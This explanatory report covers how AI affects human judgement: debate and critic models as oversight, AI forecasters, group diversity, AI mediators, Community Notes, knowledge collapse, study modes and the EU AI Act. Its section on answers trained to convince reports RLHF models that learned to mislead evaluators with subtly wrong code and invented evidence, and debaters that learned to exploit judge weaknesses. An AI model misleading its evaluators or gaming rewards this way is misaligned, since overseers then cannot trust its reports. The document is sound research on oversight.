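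A weaker AI would be cheaper than a human judge, but the effect of debate varied widely between models. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

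### Critics that look for flaws

A simpler arrangement has one AI produce an answer and another list its flaws. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model, CriticGPT, partly on programs in which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT found more bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI had hired. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human's 63% of the time.

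CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When people worked with it, they found about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. People mostly helped by filtering out bad criticism, which is easier than finding a bug because the critic has already pointed to the suspicious line.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the program is for. Suppose one critic flags three possible bugs, two of them real, and a more sensitive one flags ten, three of them real. If each flag takes five minutes to check, finding the third bug takes an extra 35 minutes. That is a good use of time for software that handles hospital prescriptions, but probably not for a program that sorts holiday photos.

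Newer work combines critics with debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker judge scores answers during training after seeing each proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. Critics and debaters still need to know more than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

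### Answers trained to convince

Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, which is risky when people can't check the answers properly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's preferences. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem.

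Training made the models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the trained models' programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tried but failed more thorough ones. Other answers supported a wrong conclusion with invented or cherry-picked evidence.

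Training can make a model's answers misleading even if the model has no intent to deceive. If evaluators can spot obvious errors but not subtle ones, training on their approval removes the obvious errors and rewards subtly wrong answers as much as right ones. The remaining errors are the ones people are worst at finding. In everyday use, this would make a chatbot look more reliable than it is, even to someone who checks its answers.

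Khan's single advisers showed the same pattern when the researchers selected their most persuasive arguments, whereas in debate more persuasive arguments favoured the truth. This is a good reason to give evaluators a critic or an opposing debater during training. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, scoring well without really doing the task. But they also cite an experiment in which debaters trained this way became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

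### A forecasting assistant that gave bad advice

Nobody can look up the answer to a question about the future, so even the best critic can attack only the reasoning. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year. One group had a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Another had a chatbot based on the same model but instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had an older, weaker model that would not make forecasts.

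The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the overconfident one reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two was not significant. The table shows average errors in units of the control group's standard deviation.

| Question | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
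| Migrants arriving in Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a research site | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the good one was more accurate on all six questions. So the benefit to people can't have come only from the quality of its forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder.

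A simpler explanation is that many people had no idea how large the answer should be. Some seem to have confused the Bitcoin network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. On that question, the median forecast in the overconfident group was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, and closer to the correct answer. Even a biased assistant can help someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of thousands.

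Schoenegger and colleagues treat the Bitcoin question as an outlier. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, as one would expect. But they decided to leave it out after seeing the results, and people with the overconfident assistant also did better than those with the good one on the share index and the number of flights. Six questions are too few to tell which assistant is more useful.

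Every group in the experiment had a chatbot, and the weak one given to the control group could have made its forecasts worse. The experiment also measured only assisted forecasts, so it didn't test whether people would do better alone on the next question. They might if they had learned to start from a base rate, but probably not if they had copied the assistant's number.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

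Forecasting systems have improved a lot since then. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that people came third and fourth and another AI came fifth. No AI had won before. In the previous contest, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each contest has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

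Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the contest, also makes a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that lucky guesses on the compared questions can't earn a bot a place. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln (bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The last column of the table converts the average score into the probability that the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 60%.

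| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 points | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between the two teams in the summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

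In the spring comparison, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. The professionals may also have used AI. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis, so the tie may be partly between AI alone and people using AI.

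Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion, using human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment for the different questions asked since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. But the sample of client work was small, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts. *Not So Fast* also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI on Metaculus, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

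### What do people still add?

Forecasts have an advantage over diagnoses because they can be averaged. If a doctor can't tell when an AI is wrong, choosing between their two diagnoses won't be more accurate than always relying on whichever of them is right more often. But if a person guesses 80 and an AI guesses 120 when the truth is 100, the average is exactly right without anyone having to know which guess to trust.

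How much averaging helps depends on how similar their errors are. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation *r*, the typical error of the average is

√((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

times the error of either alone. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the error by about 11%, and with 0.9 by only 2.5%. People who get their information and first estimate from the same AI will tend to make its mistakes, so they may add least when they rely on it most.

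The person also has to be nearly as good as the AI. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts equally beats the AI alone only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.23 times the AI's. Most people forecast much less accurately than Metaculus's professionals and probably wouldn't meet this condition. Schoenegger and colleagues noted that the human contribution would be temporary if forecasting followed the same pattern as chess. They estimated that people could improve a computer's chess play for about ten years, ending in 2004.

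People might still catch some of an AI system's errors without making a better forecast themselves. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI systems can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make. But the author expects the technical problems to be fairly easy to fix, and notes that people make the other mistakes too.

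The best human forecasters may keep an advantage for longer on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier and that, in experts' informed opinion, they are still behind top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose cities tend to hire more police when crime is already rising. A forecaster could then correctly predict more crime next year in cities that hire police than in cities that don't. A mayor who took this as a reason not to hire police would be mistaken, because the forecast reflects which cities hire police and doesn't show how hiring them would affect crime.

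## What happens to the reasoning of groups?

An AI that makes each member of a group more accurate can still make the group as a whole less accurate, because averaging people's judgements removes only the errors they don't share. The same problem limits the benefit of averaging a person's forecast with an AI's.

Suppose 100 residents each estimate the cost of a new bridge, and a typical estimate is off by £20 million. If their errors are independent, the high estimates largely cancel out the low ones, and the average of all 100 is typically off by only £2 million. Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot first. A typical estimate is then off by only £15 million, but part of that error comes from the chatbot and pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging can't remove it.

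If the errors of any two of *n* people have a correlation *r*, the typical error of the group's average is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

times the typical error of one person. For the 100 residents, this gives:

| | Correlation between errors | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, independent errors | 0 | £20 million | £2.0 million |
| No chatbot, similar errors | 0.3 | £20 million | £11.1 million |
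| Same chatbot for everyone | 0.5 | £15 million | £10.7 million |

If the residents' errors were independent to begin with, the chatbot would improve each person's estimate by a quarter but make the group's average about five times less accurate. But people who live in the same town and read the same news rarely make independent errors. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the chatbot would slightly improve the average as well.

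The theoretical paper *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also finds a drawback to relying on one shared system. In its model, AI systems that learn from local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

### Better stories that are more alike

Groups also need variety when they are looking for good ideas. If ten people each think of three ideas that nobody else has, the group can choose from 30. If an AI gives each of them five ideas from the same pool of 12, each person has more ideas, but the group has at most 12 to choose from.

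*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some writers could get ideas for short stories from a language model. Evaluators rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI while the range of stories narrows.

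Other studies from 2024 found similar effects. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites one in which people using ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct than those of people using a different creativity tool. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added about two to eight times more variety to a collection than essays by GPT-4. However, this compares human essays with AI essays, and people who edit an AI's draft may restore some of the variety.

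Work that becomes more similar isn't always worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who analysed their games with AI. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. If they only stopped playing weak openings, they lost little of value. A group can also gain variety by producing more. *One Tool, One Taste?* reports that on one art platform, the average piece by creators using AI was less novel, but they produced so much more that they contributed more novel work in total.

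These measurements mostly involve older models, so they are a poor guide to how strong the effect is now. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes the same trade-off in "vibe coding", where people make software by telling an AI what they want. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI system, task and users. Researchers have therefore begun to vary how people and AI work together. For example, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) places a person at different stages of a writing process that AI otherwise carries out.

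### A machine that looks for common ground

Other AI tools work with a whole group at once. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another, and each question took about 15 minutes:

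1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their view.
2. **Drafts.** A language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. **Predicted votes.** A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predictions as in an election.
4. **Real votes.** People rank the most promising drafts, and the winner goes back to the group.
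5. **Revision.** Everyone privately criticises the winning statement. The machine then writes new versions, and the group votes again.

The way the system counts votes favours compromises. Suppose two people want to keep the voting age at 18, two want to lower it for all elections, and one wants to lower it for local elections only. If the local option is everyone else's second choice, it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though only one person ranked it first.

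Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by asking one person in each of 75 groups to write a statement too, and offered a bonus if the group preferred it. Groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who had some training but were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

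People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average, as if four people in every 100 had moved from the smaller side to the larger one. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

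Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. It may not matter much whether the mediator is an AI, because views also converged when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

### Agreement without accuracy

A group can agree on something false. If all five members wrongly believe that most countries let 16-year-olds vote, the machine may well include this in a statement that everyone endorses. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They argue that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and that the machine should be part of a larger process that could include expert testimony. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that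 an AI could also help people learn about the issue before they give their opinions. But if they all learned from the same AI, they might all make the same errors.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives too much weight to agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a consensus, and that privacy frees people from social pressure. But people who never meet can't question one another's reasons, and that questioning is one way a group can discover it is wrong.

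A mediator could also steer the group. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant relationship. In the same study, the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than the minority's share of the group.

Other AI mediators have done worse. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they measurably influenced the outcome. People preferred discussions with a facilitator, mostly because these felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal.

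The company that runs a mediator can bias it with a few words of instruction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. Their simulations suggest that such a bias can grow as it spreads through a network.

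Bias would be harder to notice in a very large group, because nobody can easily check whether a statement fairly summarises 1,000 opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and combining the results in stages. People could inspect the statement at every stage, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

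X also has a system, Community Notes, in which people make the final decision. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice these estimates largely separate left from right. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

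This can produce a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three-quarters of the raters lean left. One note appeals to 95% of the left-leaning raters but only 20% of the others, while a second note appeals to 70% of each group. The first has more support overall, at 76% to 70%, but the algorithm ranks the second higher.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them, and X began doing this in September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

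Raters of all leanings gave the AI's notes better ratings on average than those by people, by about ten percentage points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning ones. Yet X showed 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of those by people. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

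Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the Community Notes shown in June 2026. The number of notes shown per day had grown by 86% in about a year. Of the posts shown with a note, 42% had no note by a person and 30% had none by an AI.

Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that AI adds to what people do. That is probably true of many posts, but some volunteers may have stopped writing notes because the AI had already written one. Comparing posts that AI writers can see with similar posts randomly withheld from them would show how often this happens.

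Agreement across viewpoints also doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but the study was published in 2024, before AI began writing notes. The company's AI learns from past ratings to write notes that people will find helpful. Like other training on people's approval, this could reward errors that raters don't notice, and a writer responsible for half of the notes could repeat the same error many times. Independent fact-checkers could look for such errors in a random sample of notes by AI and by people.

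### Could good advice use up shared knowledge?

People who solve a problem often leave something behind for others, such as a note, a published case or an answer on a website. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model of what happens if AI advice makes this work less worthwhile. It has four main assumptions:

- Good decisions need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge.
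- People who work on their own case also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but they ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to work.
- General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it.
- AI gives advice about the particular case but adds no general knowledge.

Without AI, a programmer with an unusual bug works out the cause and posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. With AI, she gets a fix immediately and posts nothing. She and every other programmer who does this are better off, but later programmers have less general knowledge to draw on. They then gain less from working on a problem, so they make even less effort. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears and the AI's advice becomes useless too, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

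Whether the model contains such a trap depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how sharply people cut their effort when its benefit falls. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the benefit reduces effort by 10%. With an elasticity of 5, it reduces effort by about 41%. A decline in the stock of knowledge can sustain itself until the stock reaches zero only if the elasticity is above 4.

To see why, suppose very little general knowledge is left and the amount halves again. In the model, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort only halves, so it eventually exceeds what is needed and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth and drops further below what is needed.

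If the elasticity is below 4, the trap disappears, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy people end up worse off in the long run. The threshold of 4 comes from the model's equations. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity itself. It probably differs between fields, because doctors, for example, must complete years of training however good their software is.

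AI already adds general knowledge in some fields, although the model assumes it adds none. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics. When they add such discoveries to the model, knowledge can no longer fall to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. If AI also became good enough at spreading what people learn, the benefit could outweigh the loss of effort.

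The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, but counting questions on one site can't rule out that programmers moved their discussions to private chats and company websites, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the results.

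In the model, a regulator could prevent collapse by making AI advice less accurate. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it would also mean, for example, giving a patient worse advice today to protect knowledge that others will need later. Wider sharing of what people learn always helps in the model, and it doesn't require making anyone's advice worse. A chatbot could offer to publish a fix once a programmer has confirmed that it works.

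## What do developers, employers and regulators do to keep people's judgement in use?

A programmer who gets a working fix from a chatbot can rate the answer within seconds, but whether she could find the next bug alone becomes clear only later, if anyone checks. AI developers therefore know a lot about what satisfies people and much less about what people learn. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the preference data companies use in training captures short-term preferences, so a model that does well on it may not serve people's long-term interests. Commercial pressure also favours short-term satisfaction, since people rate flattering replies more highly and some dislike tools that make them stop and think.

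### Rewarding a tool for what people learn

A developer could instead reward a tool for what people can do later without it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for fictional people, such as an obese man who wants to become more flexible. A simulated AI was right on 71% to 75% of the questions.

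For each question, the program chose one of four actions:

- give no help
- show an explanation without a recommendation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- show a recommendation with an explanation
- offer a button that reveals both

Its choice depended on five facts: whether the person enjoys effortful thinking, which of four concepts the question tested (such as safety), whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that concept so far, and how well they had done on a short test at the start. The concept has four possible values and each of the other facts has two, so there are 64 possible combinations, or states.

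The reward for each action was

(1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and λ is the weight given to learning.

Suppose a recommendation gives people an 80% chance of answering correctly at first and a 50% chance on the later test, while an explanation alone gives them 70% and 65%. If only immediate accuracy counts (λ = 0), the recommendation scores higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.70. If immediate and later accuracy count equally (λ = 0.5), the explanation scores slightly higher, at 0.675 compared with 0.65.

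Buçinca and colleagues trained the program on the answers of 142 people who had received randomly chosen help, then tested it on 316 new people and later on another 964. When the researchers rewarded the program only for immediate accuracy, people answered more accurately than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 75%, while people working alone scored 59% and the AI alone scored 71%.

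Rewarding learning worked much less well. In the first experiment, people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the version that rewarded learning than from the one that rewarded accuracy, but no more than from seeing a recommendation every time. In the larger second experiment, the versions did not differ significantly in how much people learned. A short session gives people little time to learn, so the program received only a weak signal.

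The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the program had information on when the AI was wrong and often withheld the AI's advice in those cases. A real system could only estimate when the AI was wrong.

In the second experiment, people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they were more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. The same design can therefore improve unaided performance and increase over-reliance, so a developer who measures only one may miss a problem with the other.

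### Study modes and how students leave them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced learning modes in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a setting in which ChatGPT asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks the student's understanding. The setting uses the same models as ordinary ChatGPT, with extra instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts.

Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports a test by Common Sense Media, which publishes guides for parents. Researchers asked ChatGPT about *To Kill a Mockingbird*, then told it to put its answer in one paragraph with a few typos, so that it would sound as if a ninth grader had written it. Ordinary ChatGPT did so, but study mode refused.

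Students can switch off ChatGPT's study mode with one press of the Backspace key on a computer, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. When study mode launched, OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to require it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Parents can now schedule hours in which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, and some universities can require it for ordinary conversations. Neither setting covers customised versions of ChatGPT or its project folders, and the parents' schedule doesn't affect existing conversations.

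Many students try to get around guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools and found that 49% ignored guidance, 21% reworded their questions to avoid it and 18% asked outright for answers. Students also shifted from exploring a topic to getting answers during assessment periods, when they have the most reason to turn a study mode off.

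Students who stay in a study mode may still get the answer. *TeachLM* (2025) describes an informal test in which researchers tried all three companies' modes dozens of times. The modes sometimes gave answers away and tended to ask multiple-choice questions instead of open ones. The models have changed since, but OpenAI still warns that its study mode may sometimes answer directly.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from the company's randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources, such as Google and YouTube, without AI. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems cut into some students' study time.

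The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode is better than the ordinary version, which users can easily switch to. The Turkish trial did compare a plain chatbot with one that gave hints, and only the plain one harmed learning.

OpenAI is also working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The measures include whether students persist with difficult tasks and how well they monitor their own studying. If these measures prove reliable, developers could use them to reward models for slower gains that Buçinca's short experiments could hardly detect.

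### Testing whether models support independent thinking

OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models. Developers also publish general principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training data from such documents, but that human feedback still plays a central role. A model may therefore learn both from a principle that favours independent thinking and from users who reward quick answers. Researchers have to test the model to find out which has more influence.

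In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency, or people's capacity to shape their own future. These include correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Each model received 500 invented messages per behaviour.

In the learning test, a simulated user asks for guidance but not the answer. Another AI model marks the reply out of ten, taking off seven points if the reply gives the answer and four if it asks no guiding questions. The average score was 33.5%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62.0%. Models typically explained the whole solution and then stated the answer.

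Newer models still have trouble supporting people's learning and skill development. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. In this area, the models showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of the conversations that tested for that.

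In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student insisted, it wrote the entire essay. This pressure makes ImpactBench harder than a single-message test, so comparing scores from the two can't show whether models have improved.

A low score isn't always a failure. Someone who writes well and needs an outline quickly may lose little by letting an AI write it, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer lower-scoring models. Both benchmarks also use simulated users, so a high score doesn't show that real people learn more.

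Support for agency can also decline from one model to the next. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% or higher at keeping social boundaries, for example by refusing to be a user's partner, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. If developers published such scores with every new model, users could at least see when a behaviour had got worse.

### Funding tools for reasoning

Companies have little reason to build tools whose benefits appear too late to help sell them, so foundations provide some of the funding. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks on pilot projects that help people reason and coordinate. Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discussed several kinds of tool on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, including ones for collective fact-checking and scenario planning.

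Twelve weeks is long enough to build a prototype and see whether people can use it. Testing whether it improves their unaided reasoning months later would take a longer project, which funders could pay for separately once a prototype looks promising.

### What employers can do

Employers have a direct interest in their workers' judgement because they often bear the consequences when a worker misses an AI's mistake. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, proposes that organisations tell people when to question or verify an AI's output, require people to take part in high-impact decisions, and avoid approving outputs by default. It also recommends training people and regularly reviewing how much they rely on AI.

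Such reviews can't rely only on asking people whether they depend on AI. In interviews with junior software developers for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), nearly all said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One thought that colleagues become "hostage to a prompt" but did not see the problem in his own work.

Employers could learn more by planting errors in the AI's output, as researchers do, and counting how many a worker catches. This would take time, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If a worker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The employer would also have to remove any missed errors before they did harm. Planted errors might also keep people alert.

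Of these measures, training people before they get access to AI has the most direct evidence, but the results are mixed. In Qazi's first trial, flawed AI recommendations still misled physicians who had received training. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Bocconi University researchers with over 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work, and an exercise in causal reasoning had separate benefits. But better work on an assignment doesn't show that the students would notice an AI's errors or reason better without AI.

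Scheduled work without AI is close to what Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. The colonoscopy studies offer some indirect evidence, because doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan, so it isn't clear that alternating between work with and without AI is enough to preserve a skill. An employer with many workers could test this by randomly assigning them different amounts of AI-free work and comparing their unaided performance after a year.

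### Awareness of automation bias under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. They will apply to systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association.

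The main weakness of this part of Article 14 is that people can know about automation bias and still fall into it. Buçinca and colleagues told their participants that the AI was prone to error, yet many still followed it when it was wrong. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study either. The interviews with developers also suggest that people may recognise the danger in general but think it applies only to others.

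Article 14 requires more than awareness, but the power to override a system helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. A stricter rule could require providers to test the system and its overseers together. Suppose one system for assessing loan applications makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and its overseers catch 10% of them, while another makes 70 errors and its overseers catch 60%. If the overseers never overturn a correct decision, 45 errors remain with the first system and 28 with the second, so a bank that compared only the systems' own accuracy would choose the one that leaves more errors.
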